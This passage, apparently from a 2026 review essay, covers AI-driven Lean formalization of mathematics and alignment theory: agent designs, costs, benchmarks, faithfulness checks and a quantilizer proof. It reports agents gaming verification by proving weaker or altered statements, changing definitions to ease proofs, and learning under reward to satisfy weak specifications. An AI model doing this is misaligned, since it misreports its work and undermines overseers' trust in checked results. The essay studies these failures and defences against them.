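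Only about 12% of the runs led to a change in the shared code. About half of all tokens went to runs that never finished, mostly because of technical problems and restarts. Against their instructions, some agents also wasted effort trying to prove theorems that the book only mentions. For one of these, a formula for counting domino tilings, they began to develop an entire theory that the book doesn't contain.

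Coordination broke down most seriously over the Bender–Knuth involution, a map that rearranges the numbers in a table. The textbook takes five pages to define it. Agents working on different results wrote two separate definitions, each wrong in a different way. Provers proved the lemmas that happened to hold for a wrong definition and found counterexamples to others, but didn't trace the problem to the definitions. Gloeckle and colleagues paused the run several times and had separate agents write detailed reports on what was blocking progress.

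### Keeping one mistake from spreading

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, designed a system to contain such mistakes. Three of them, Yuanhe Zhang, Lee and Liu, had also built the Lean library for Gaussian concentration and regression. LeanMarathon keeps its whole plan in one Lean file, called a blueprint, which pairs every lemma with an explanation in ordinary mathematical language. Four kinds of agents work on it:

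- A blueprinter splits the source proof into lemmas and writes their Lean statements.
- A reviewer compares the main theorems with target statements that people supplied, before any proving starts. It can report problems but can't edit the file.
- Each worker proves one lemma whose dependencies already have proofs. It first looks for errors in the statement and tests it on simple cases. It can add helper lemmas but can't change the statement.
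- A refiner repairs the plan when a reviewer or worker reports a problem.

An automatic check accepts or rejects every change. It compiles the file and rejects any lemma that no later result uses, because agents that drift from the goal tend to prove irrelevant lemmas.

LeanMarathon formalized seven theorems from two recent papers on problems that Paul Erdős and others had posed. Its three runs took about 12, 12 and 41 hours, not counting time spent waiting for the automatic checks, and proved 258 lemmas and theorems in total. During this work, it found that a claimed estimate would imply 1 ≤ 0 and corrected the estimate's hypotheses. Aristotle, a commercial agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

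The final runs needed no human help, but researchers had to correct the system's design first. Early versions let Lean's automatic tactics search without a reproducible limit, and some searches held up the whole build. The researchers noticed this in the logs and set a limit.

### A subject with little in the library

Asymptotic statistics studies how estimates behave as the sample grows, and it provides the usual error bars for fitted parameters. Mathlib has some of the necessary probability theory but few of the statistical concepts, so Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed the system in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* to build up a library while it proves theorems.

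A manager assigns tasks to seven kinds of specialists. A planner divides the source proof into lemmas, and a scaffolder writes their Lean statements. For risky lemmas, a scout searches Mathlib and reports whether the necessary results exist, can be assembled from others, or are missing. Each executor proves one lemma in a separate copy of the project, and a reviewer examines the result. An integrator then merges the accepted work, removes duplicates and rebuilds the whole project, since proofs that compile separately may not compile together. The integrator also moves generally useful lemmas into a shared part of the library.

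The seventh specialist, an auditor, compares every assumption with the source textbook, so that an executor can't get past a hard step by assuming it. An executor that gets stuck reports the reason. If an assumption seems to be missing, the case goes to the auditor. If the lemma looks false, a scout tests it, and if the scout refutes it, the planner finds another route.

The resulting library includes five main theorems on the distribution and efficiency of estimators. Some concern semiparametric models, which combine a few parameters of interest with an unknown function.

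### From November 2025 to November 2026

In November 2025, Shangtong Zhang concluded that a language model could not have formalized the convergence of Q-learning with little or no human help. Models could already prove many statements that someone else had written in Lean, but Zhang thought they could not yet reliably translate statements into Lean or design a framework that others could extend.

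Zhang's evidence included Gauss, an agent from the company Math Inc. that had formalized the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes are below a given number. Gauss started from milestones that people had already formalized, and it followed an 83-page plan that people had written and repeatedly revised when Gauss failed. The plan was detailed enough to include the lemma that the absolute value of a positive number is the number itself.

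Zhang, Lee and Liu also had to plan in detail when they built their learning theory library with Claude Opus 4.5. With loose instructions, the agent failed about 70% of the time. The first-attempt failure rate fell to about 15% when they gave it the exact Lean statement, the names of useful lemmas, a step-by-step proof plan and limits on what it could change. Retrying with the same instructions almost never helped. One part of the proof of the Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality took four versions of the instructions, because the first three did not deal with a function that is sometimes negative. The agent proved about 15% of the library's results alone. For about 40% it worked from a full written proof, and another 15% needed direct human intervention.

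The need for detailed plans then fell quickly. In March 2026, Gauss finished formalizing the optimal packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Human experts had set up the project and done the early work, but, according to Gloeckle and colleagues, Gauss turned 40 pages of research articles into 200,000 lines of Lean.

In August, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic announced in September. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. Its agents used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat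 by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, already had a five-year grant to formalize the theorem. Claude followed a 1995 exposition of the original proof, while Buzzard was working on a more modern one.

In November, AI helped find and formalize the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The first version had 17 million lines of Lean, and a version posted on 25 November had 76,000. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer.

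Better models also depend less on how their work is organized. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) formalized two papers, one in number theory and one in measure theory. With Kimi-K2.6, the system finished within a limit of 2,000 model calls only if it kept a queue of tasks. With GPT-5.5, it finished both papers in every configuration tested.

Bai and colleagues' system translated about 96% of statements correctly, so Zhang's doubt about translation has not held up well. Zhang's doubt about extensible frameworks has held up better, since Anthropic describes the Fermat code as not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

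Individual researchers can now use these methods too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results. But a lot of AI-written mathematics still comes without Lean code. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and according to Xena, about 45% of them included Lean code. Three of the papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error.

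### What the benchmarks measure

Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last entry without a formal proof on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems. The list had served as a benchmark for 20 years, and newer benchmarks test narrower skills.

*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can translate definitions and statements from a logic textbook into Lean. Its benchmark, LCS-Bench, gives the model one of 327 items from the book, the Lean code that the item depends on, and a template that fixes the names. The model must supply the missing code, which contains 6.5 declarations on average. A program accepts a definition or theorem statement only if Lean can match it to a reference version by unfolding definitions or using an automatic tactic. The best of 17 models scored 20.3% on the translation tasks.

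Some of the roughly 80% of translations that the program didn't match may be correct, because two correct definitions can differ too much in form for it to match them. The templates only partly prevent this. In a real project, later proofs also expose many bad definitions, which agents can then repair.

RLM25 tests the translation of statements from research-level Lean projects. LeanFlow scored 75.7% on the part taken from an additive combinatorics project. The scoring method counts a translation as correct if Lean's automatic tactics can prove it equivalent to the reference statement, so a correct translation can fail if the tactics don't find the proof.

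*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that an agent based on Claude Code solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a proof-based mathematics contest for undergraduates, in Lean, but needed up to $1,000 and 34 hours for a single problem. LeanMarathon formalized four theorems from one research paper for $257, but it started from written proofs, while the Putnam agent had to find its own.

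None of these benchmarks covers learning theory. Results on Bai and colleagues' 20 optimization papers are the closest guide to how well a system would handle the theorems behind alignment methods.

### What completed projects have cost

*EconCSLib* (2026), a library for research on economics and computation, is the largest collection of formalized papers with a published cost. In July 2026 it contained 20 complete and 4 partial formalizations. Its logged tokens would have cost about $16,400 at list prices, but the author had free access to a $200-a-month subscription that covered them.

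| Project | Date | Human work | Lines of Lean | AI models and fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shangtong Zhang, reinforcement learning | November 2025 | One person, three months part-time, starting with no knowledge of Lean | about 10,000 | Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot as assistants |
| Zhang, Lee and Liu, learning theory | Early 2026 | About 500 hours of supervised work | about 30,000 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
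| Gloeckle and colleagues, combinatorics textbook | March 2026 | A few interventions during one week | 130,000 | Claude Opus 4.5, about $100,000 |
| Feng and colleagues, logic textbook | 2026 | About six person-months by experts | 85,000 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues, two papers | June 2026 | None during the final runs | 23,105 | GPT-5.5, $1,070 |
| *EconCSLib*, 24 papers | July 2026 | Review of statements not yet done | 986,391 | GPT-5.5, about $16,400 at list prices |
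| Anthropic, Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | Little during an 11-day run | 13 million | Claude |
| Bai and colleagues, 20 papers | November 2026 | Review and repair by four experts | 110,910 | GPT-5.6-Terra, 2.2 billion tokens |

Zhang, Lee and Liu needed about 17 hours of human work per thousand lines. Shangtong Zhang needed about 26, assuming part-time means 20 hours a week. The logic textbook took about 12, counting six person-months as roughly 1,000 hours.

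Model fees per thousand lines were about $770 for the combinatorics textbook, $46 for LeanMarathon, and about $17 for *EconCSLib* if the log covers the whole library. Much of the difference between the first two comes from the textbook's wasted runs. Gloeckle and colleagues think their method could become 3 to 10 times cheaper without better models. LeanMarathon's figure excludes the labour of designing and tuning the system.

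The $100,000 for the textbook is an estimate, because the logs didn't record how much of the input qualified for a discount. An agent resends its whole conversation to the model at every turn, and providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed. Without any discount, the bill would have been about $430,000.

Bai and colleagues' 2.2 billion tokens are hard to price for the same reason. If their count includes discounted input in the same proportion as in *EconCSLib*, where it made up 97% of the tokens, they would cost about $1,600 at that project's average price per token, or $80 per paper. If their count leaves out discounted input, they would cost about $50,000 by the same comparison, or $2,500 per paper. Neither figure includes the supporting library or the final shortening of the proofs.

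Gloeckle and colleagues say that their fees are equal to or lower than the cost of human experts, which is plausible. At 17 hours per thousand lines, the textbook would have taken about 2,200 hours, or $110,000 at $50 an hour. Experts working without AI would probably have needed longer.

### Why lines are a poor unit

The two versions of the Riemann hypothesis proof establish the same theorem, but one is more than 200 times as long as the other. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines in the Fermat proof are generated boilerplate. Among Bai and colleagues' papers, a 23-page paper on an algorithm with friction took 15,639 lines, while the 20-page FISTA paper took 2,210.

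Cost per line also makes bad work look cheaper, because duplication lowers it, while shortening a proof or reusing an existing theorem raises it. The textbook agents, for example, defined one data type three times. They later merged two of the definitions but kept the third because about 8,000 lines of supporting code depended on it.

Cost per target is a better measure. It was about $300 for each theorem or definition in the textbook and $150 for each of LeanMarathon's seven theorems. But targets vary in difficulty, and the cost of each depends heavily on what the library already contains. LeanMarathon's third run, for example, reused everything from the second.

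For this reason, Gloeckle and colleagues recommend formalizing textbooks before research papers. They estimate that modern research relies on 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. At $100,000 each, these would cost between $100 million and $1 billion to formalize, or a tenth of that if costs fall as far as they think possible. Some of this work has begun. Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, lists a Lean formalization of the Stacks Project, a very large online reference work on algebraic geometry.

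### Costs after the proof compiles

Someone still has to compare the Lean statements with the source. *EconCSLib* says this takes a lot of human work and leaves open how such projects will find people to do it. In Bai and colleagues' project, four experts read ten papers each, so that two experts examined every paper. For the logic textbook, experts gave feedback on more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. Gloeckle and colleagues only spot-checked the key statements in the textbook they formalized.

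Even correct code may need rewriting before others can use it. In one of the optimization papers, the AI-written definition of a trajectory took a function's first and second derivatives as separate inputs, so every later theorem had to assume that these inputs were the function's derivatives. Bai and colleagues rewrote the definition using Mathlib's gradient, which made the later theorems shorter and easier to read.

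A Lean project needs upkeep for as long as anyone wants to use it. It compiles with particular versions of Lean and Mathlib, and Mathlib's contributors regularly rename and generalize its contents. Unless someone updates the project, it stays on the old versions, and newer projects can't easily build on it. Agents can do some of the updating, and Bai and colleagues' system already replaces names that Mathlib has marked as outdated. Longer developments have more code to update and recompile, so it helps to shorten a proof even after Lean has accepted it.

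Merging a development into Mathlib passes most of this upkeep to Mathlib's maintainers, but they have to review the development first. Mathlib has grown at a roughly constant rate in recent years. Even without its boilerplate, the Fermat proof is more than four times the size of Mathlib.

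## How do we know that the formal statement says what the paper means?

An AI agent that can't prove a theorem may prove a slightly different one instead. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions meant to prevent this. They describe wrong or empty statements as the main failure of autoformalization and tell the agent to leave a hard proof open if necessary, since "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem". Lean can't enforce this advice, because the easier theorem is also true. People make the same kinds of mistake, usually without noticing.

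### How a valid proof can prove too little

If a formal theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. Suppose a theorem about stochastic gradient descent assumes a constant step size α > 0 and that the squared step sizes have a finite sum. No α satisfies both, so one could prove from these assumptions that training finishes in one step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a case from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. One problem concerned the shortest period of an infinite word, and its Lean version treated 0 as a possible period. Every word repeats after 0 letters, so no word met the hypotheses, and a model could prove the result without any combinatorics. CombiBench has since corrected the problem.

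**A definition can make the claim trivial.** If someone defines the data distribution D as the uniform distribution over the training sample, the population risk equals the empirical risk, so the generalization gap is zero and every bound on it holds. Language models also produce cruder examples. In *Lean-GAP* (2026), a data set of graduate algebra problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 85 statements whose entire conclusion was `True`.

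**The conclusion as a field of a structure.** A structure in Lean bundles objects together with proofs about them:

```lean
structure ReliableLearner where
  learn    : Sample → Rule
  reliable : ∀ D, failureProbability learn D ≤ 0.05
```

The theorem "every ReliableLearner fails with probability at most 5%" has a one-word proof, `reliable`, because the structure includes that bound as a field. This is harmless if someone then constructs a ReliableLearner, since Lean requires a proof of the bound to do so. Otherwise there may be no such learners, and the theorem would be vacuous. `#print axioms` doesn't list the field or any other hypothesis.

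**Weaker quantifiers.** Earlier sections gave two examples, a bound for each rule separately instead of for all rules at once, and a regression theorem whose constants could depend on the sample size. A definition of PAC learnability can go wrong in a similar way:

```
correct:  for every ε and d there is an n that works for every distribution D
weaker:   for every ε, d and distribution D there is an n that works
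```

The class of all finite sets of natural numbers has infinite VC dimension and isn't PAC learnable, yet it meets the weaker definition, which lets the number of examples n depend on the distribution D. Suppose a learner labels a number positive only if it was positive in the sample. If D is uniform over k numbers and all of them are positive, the learner needs about 3k examples to see 95% of them. Each distribution therefore has a large enough n, but no single n is enough for every distribution because k can be arbitrarily large.

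Reordering quantifiers can also make a statement trivially true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set has a maximum, meaning that some x satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If the quantifiers are swapped, x may depend on y, and choosing x = y always works.

**Default values.** Suppose a safety standard requires an error rate of at most 1% in every category of dangerous request. A category with no test cases has an error rate of 0/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the untested category passes. Some errors of this kind are easier to notice. The preference-learning bound of Pukdee and colleagues divides by connectivity, so it gives no guarantee when connectivity is zero. A literal Lean version would guarantee zero error in that case, which is false, so anyone trying to prove it would get stuck and find the problem.

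Many unfaithful statements are less dramatic. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of a formalized textbook, found that the most common problem was a Lean statement covering only part of the textbook's statement. It also repeatedly found extra hypotheses. *Discover and Prove* (2026) lists weakened goals, extra premises, and statements that give away the answer among the common flaws of existing benchmarks. But an extra hypothesis isn't always a mistake, because papers on learning theory often leave out measurability assumptions, and adding them may repair the theorem.

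### The von Neumann–Morgenstern case

*From Axioms to Algorithms* presents its formalization of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a foundation for AI alignment with machine-checked guarantees. The theorem concerns an agent that compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over finitely many outcomes. If its preferences obey certain axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The paper reports Lean proofs that this function exists and is unique up to scale and a constant, but its appendix only outlines the last steps of the existence proof.

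The trouble starts with the continuity axiom. Write p ≽ q if the agent likes p at least as much as q, and p ≻ q if it likes p strictly more. In the paper's version, whenever p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, there must be α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that

```
αp + (1−α)r  ≻  q        and        q  ≻  βp + (1−β)r
```

Suppose an agent strictly prefers a holiday in Paris (p) to one in a remote village (r), and take q = p. The axiom then requires some gamble between Paris and the village to be strictly better than Paris. But the paper also proves, from its independence axiom, that every such gamble is strictly worse than Paris. An agent that obeys all the axioms must therefore be indifferent between all lotteries. The theorem as printed covers only such agents, and a utility of 0 for every outcome represents their preferences. The usual axiom applies only when p ≻ q ≻ r, which rules out q = p.

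The paper states that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but the code it prints for this claim checks only independence. Trying to prove continuity for an agent that prefers Paris to the village would have exposed the error.

`AlignedAIPreferences`, the structure that defines an aligned AI, includes the same axioms. Every AI that fits the definition is therefore indifferent between all outcomes, including catastrophic ones. The structure also has two alignment conditions as fields:

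- **Safety.** For every lottery that could lead to a catastrophe, there must be a lottery that the AI likes at least as much. The same lottery qualifies, so the condition is empty. Requiring a strictly better lottery would make the structure contradictory as soon as any outcome counted as catastrophic.
- **Deference.** According to the paper's explanation, the AI should prefer p to q if people prefer p to everything that they prefer q to. The Lean code has p and q the wrong way round. If people prefer a cure to a disease, the AI must like the disease at least as much as the cure.

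For reward learning, the paper declares its main claim as an axiom. The claim is that a reward model's preferences are complete and transitive if the model fits a nonempty data set without direct contradictions. If the preferences come from comparing expected utilities, the claim is easy to prove. But the code uses that comparison only by default, so a "reward model" can have any preference relation, including one that relates only the pairs in the data set. Such a relation fits the data but isn't complete. The axiom is therefore false, and Lean can prove anything from it. The utility theorem doesn't need this axiom.

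In the section on safe exploration, the safety guarantee is a structure field, and the only lemma returns another field of the same structure. The text also describes a regret bound as verified, but the printed code doesn't define regret.

The paper's only concrete example of preferences that obey the axioms is a placeholder that returns "yes" for every comparison between stocks, which represents indifference between all of them. The paper assumes without proof that this placeholder obeys the axioms. The assumption is correct because total indifference is the only way to obey them. The function meant to extract utilities returns 0 for every stock, although a comment in the code lists 0.85 for Apple.

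This paper contains an empty condition, properties assumed as fields, and a continuity axiom that contradicts any strict preference. The reversed deference condition fits none of the five categories above, and finding it takes a careful reader or a worked example. Correcting the continuity axiom and separately handling the cases where q is as good as p or as bad as r should repair the main theorem.

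### How often translations are wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Lean accepts a wrong translation. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks. It could search for relevant results and see Lean's error messages, and 198 of its translations compiled. Two AI judges rejected 67 of those, and when three people reviewed the rejections, a majority found real errors in 54. At least 27% of the translations that compiled were therefore wrong. An agent can make a translation compile by changing what it states. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the increase in translations that compiled, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional ones.

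Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made a total of 454 attempts. GPT-5.2, as a judge, rejected 54 of their translations that compiled, but a closer review found real errors in only 4 of those. AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5, also did the closer review, which didn't cover translations that the judge had accepted.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) checks formal statements without relying on a judge's opinion. A competition problem normally has one correct answer, so if Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the statement must be wrong. This test flagged 1.8% of problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the other experiments it flagged 225 statements, including 17 that two AI judges had both called faithful. The judges changed their verdicts once they learned that Lean had accepted proofs of two answers.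 The test misses any wrong statement that still allows only one answer.

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole paper. In Bai and colleagues' project on optimization papers, experts found that about 4% of items had changed in meaning, or roughly one per paper. If the changed item is a definition, the error may affect every theorem that uses it.

Translation is less reliable when the source contains a mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) tests a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the system had corrected a small slip, such as a missing matrix transpose, because the code wouldn't compile otherwise, even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning. The same kind of correction could hide an error in a research paper, because the formalization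 would prove a corrected theorem while appearing to confirm the published one.

Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. One disagreement was about a statement that a map is injective and preserves multiplication. The Lean version stated only that the map is injective, because its type already guaranteed that it preserves multiplication. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it. Also, 18 of the 227 source statements were false as written or had lost necessary context.

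*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) reports higher agreement. A second expert revised the first expert's annotations and left about 90% of the links between informal and formal passages unchanged. But the second expert could see the first one's work, which makes agreement more likely.

### Fixing the statement before the proof

One defence is to write the statement in a separate file before anyone tries to prove it. Reservoir's *Comparator* page documents a tool that then checks whether a proof establishes exactly that statement. The person who wants the proof writes a Challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the prover supplies a Solution file. Comparator compiles both in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the computer, and checks three things:

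1. The theorem has the same statement in both files, and every definition that the statement uses is also the same.
2. The proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
3. The proof kernel accepts the Solution. Users can also require acceptance by nanoda, the independent checker.

The guarantee depends on the sandbox and the proof kernel working correctly, and on the Challenge file and everything it imports being trustworthy. Comparator can't check whether the Challenge is faithful to the paper. If the Challenge contained the faulty continuity axiom, Comparator would accept a valid proof of the resulting theorem.

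Comparator reduces how much people have to read. A participant in a Zulip Chat Archive (2025) thread says of SafeVerify, an earlier tool of the same kind, that once the files match, only the smaller one needs a mathematical review. Reservoir's *lean eval* page describes a benchmark that works this way. Each problem statement is written once, and a solution counts only if Comparator accepts it.

In another Zulip Chat Archive (2025) thread, Jason Rute warns that these tools also sometimes reject correct proofs because of a tiny difference in form, and Eric Wieser adds that identical text can mean different things in different files.

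Comparator gives a weaker guarantee when the Challenge leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. Suppose the prover must supply a formula for the smallest sample size that guarantees learning. The prover could define the "formula" as the smallest sample size that guarantees learning, and the proof would be immediate. Reservoir therefore advises users to have a person or another program check every such definition.

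Writing the Challenge can be the hard part. Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that expert mathematicians spent a month translating the statement of a single theorem, the key intermediate result in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized recent work by Peter Scholze. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement was already in Mathlib. A Challenge for the debate theorem would also have to define the protocol, the oracle and the Lipschitz condition.

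### Testing a statement

Software developers test programs on cases where they know the answer, and people can test formal statements the same way, by trying to prove short extra theorems called sanity lemmas. A useful one for a definition of PAC learnability is that the class of finite sets of natural numbers isn't learnable, which is provable for the correct definition and false for the weaker one. In *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto, who runs a programme on AI and mathematics at the US defence research agency DARPA, suggests generalizing this by deriving consequences from the formal statement and comparing them with the ones people have stated informally.

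Another sanity lemma shows that at least one object satisfies all the hypotheses, so the hypotheses don't contradict each other. But the object has to be typical. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern case, an indifferent agent satisfies the axioms, so a lemma about that agent would have given false reassurance, whereas a lemma about an agent that prefers Paris to the village would have failed.

A program can do part of this work. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiles the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory. A formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted this check. An AI system had translated the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and the translation looked faithful, but a review of the proof showed that two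 hypotheses contradicted each other. The check can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use.

Two people can also formalize a theorem separately and prove their versions equivalent. Someone did this for the natural latents conjecture by deriving a handwritten statement from Lorell's theorem. Equivalence alone is weak evidence that two statements mean the same thing, because any two theorems are logically equivalent, and a person can prove each without using the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore required each proof to use the other statement and limited how long the program could search. The program proved 113 of 183 pairs of translations equivalent and left the other 70 undecided.

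Comparing definitions is more informative, because two definitions must agree in every case to be equivalent. Anyone who tried to prove Gupta's definition of PAC learnability equivalent to the one used by Campos and colleagues would soon find that they differ on non-measurable events. But if both definitions contain the same misreading, a proof that they are equivalent won't reveal it.

Some projects publish a record of what each theorem leaves out. According to the opening of formal-mathfin's documentation, 19 of its 804 results prove less than their names suggest. Its list of limitations gives 20, and the totals add up only with that number. Eleven of the 20 assume a structure that contains the textbook conclusion, six cover only special cases, and three assume an important intermediate result. People have to keep such a record up to date, but it lets readers find these gaps without going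 through hundreds of Lean files.

The library also combines several of these defences for a theorem about measures of financial risk. Its Challenge file uses only Mathlib's definitions, and the Solution must prove the theorem and show that its hypothesis can be satisfied. The Challenge describes risk in terms of financial positions and the library in terms of losses, so the Solution has to prove that the two conventions match. Comparator rechecks the files every month with six proof kernels.

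### When the prover tries to mislead

Experienced users disagree about whether proof assistants can withstand a prover that deliberately tries to get an invalid proof accepted. Some argue that developers designed these systems to catch honest mistakes, and that an AI model trained to get proofs accepted will find whatever weaknesses remain. Others reply that proof assistants are much closer to secure than any other check on AI output, and that the remaining problems need engineering, not new ideas.

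Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, checked which axioms each apparently successful proof depended on. On a benchmark of 659 competition problems, this check removed between 4 and 19 of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's proofs, depending on the search method and the number of attempts. All of the removed proofs had compiled and passed a search for the word `sorry`, the normal safeguards, but they still depended on a missing proof. The axiom check that caught them is routine, and Comparator also makes it.

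Weak statements are harder to defend against. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the programs. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models had learned to satisfy weak specifications without writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications, another training run raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The verifier had correctly checked the specifications it was given, so a better proof kernel would not have helped.

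The optimists therefore have the better case about proofs, but the pessimists have the better case about statements. A target file gives little protection if the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof. For this reason, some users write their main statements by hand, and there is a proposal to do the same for alignment theorems.

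## Which alignment guarantees could be checked next, and at what price?

The proposal to write alignment statements by hand appeared in 2026 on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. The applicant, a mathematician with some Lean experience, would write the definitions, theorem statements and conjectures without AI and leave most of the proofs to AI systems. Possible targets include the work of John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, results from Yoshua Bengio's safety organization LawZero, and older ideas from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) such as quantilizers and logical induction.

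For each result, the applicant would publish a short article containing only the definitions and statements, along with a Lean target file that has `sorry` in place of the proofs. The target file would include sanity lemmas, and Comparator would check the AI-written solutions against it. The applicant has seen Claude Code change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. If time allowed, the project would also test how well people spot deliberately misleading formalizations and pay bounties for proofs of open statements.

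The minimum budget is $7,000, for two months at $3,500 a month, including $3,000 for salary and $200 for AI. The maximum is $30,000, for six months at $5,000 a month. The page showed no bids in July 2026, and there is no public sign of funding since.

The applicant admits that theoretical alignment lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. This is a serious problem for some of the targets and irrelevant to others. A result is ready for formalization if existing definitions are enough to state it, the libraries contain the theorems its proof uses, and the written proof is short enough to formalize with the available resources.

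### An easy case: the quantilizer

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). She worried that an agent that maximizes a utility function can do great harm if the function leaves something out. For example, an agent tasked with making money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks these actions by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. *When to use quantilization* explains that this might help because people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

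Let p0(a) be the base probability of action a, and let w(a) be the share of that probability that falls in the top fraction. This share is 1 above the cutoff, 0 below it, and possibly something in between at the cutoff itself. The quantilizer takes action a with probability

```
p(a)  =  w(a) p0(a) / q
```

Suppose three actions, from best to worst, have base probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and q is 0.4. The quantilizer keeps all of the best action's probability and a fifth of the second's, so it chooses them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25.

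Since w(a) is at most 1, p(a) is at most p0(a)/q. If each action has a hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0, multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

```
Σ p(a) c(a)  ≤  (1/q) Σ p0(a) c(a)
```

With q = 0.01 and an expected base cost of 0.00001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.001. If a disaster has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, the base distribution causes a disaster once in 100,000 actions, and the quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000. The quantilizer reaches that limit when every disastrous action is in the top 1%. Over 1,000 independent decisions, its chance of causing at least one disaster could therefore be as high as 63%, compared with 1% for the base distribution.

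The costs can't be negative. Otherwise a cost of 1 on one action could cancel a cost of −1 on another under the base distribution, and the bound would be 0 even if the quantilizer always took the action with cost 1.

In Lean, the statement and a complete proof might look like this (an uncompiled illustration):

```lean
theorem quantilizer_cost {A : Type*} [Fintype A]
    (p₀ w cost : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ) (hq : 0 < q)
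    (h_base : ∀ a, 0 ≤ p₀ a)
    (h_keep : ∀ a, w a ≤ 1)
    (h_cost : ∀ a, 0 ≤ cost a) :
    ∑ a, (w a * p₀ a / q) * cost a ≤ (1 / q) * ∑ a, p₀ a * cost a := by
  rw [Finset.mul_sum]
  apply Finset.sum_le_sum
  intro a _
  have h : w a * (p₀ a * cost a) ≤ p₀ a * cost a :=
    mul_le_of_le_one_left (mul_nonneg (h_base a) (h_cost a)) (h_keep a)
  calc w a * p₀ a / q * cost a
      = w a * (p₀ a * cost a) / q := by ring
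    _ ≤ p₀ a * cost a / q := div_le_div_of_nonneg_right h hq.le
    _ = 1 / q * (p₀ a * cost a) := by ring
```

The proof uses five facts from Mathlib:

- `Finset.mul_sum` moves the factor 1/q inside the sum.
- `Finset.sum_le_sum` compares two sums term by term. It belongs to the file Mathlib's *Big operators on a finset in ordered groups*.
- `mul_nonneg` shows that a product of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative.
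- `mul_le_of_le_one_left` shows that multiplying a nonnegative number by something no larger than 1 can't increase it.
- `div_le_div_of_nonneg_right` divides both sides of an inequality by q.

The tactic `ring` does the remaining algebra.

The theorem doesn't involve utility, so it holds for any way of keeping a fraction q of the base distribution, including keeping the worst actions. Utility matters for a companion result, that no other distribution with p(a) ≤ p0(a)/q for every a has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer. The quantilizer gives every action with utility above the cutoff the largest probability allowed, and every action below the cutoff probability zero. Any other permitted distribution can therefore only move probability from actions at or above the cutoff to actions at or below it, which can't raise the expected utility.

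Someone proving both results would define a quantilizer in full, including its cutoff and the condition that the kept shares add up to q. They should also prove that a quantilizer exists for every q above 0 and up to 1, to show that the definition isn't empty. That would probably take more Lean code than proving the cost bound.

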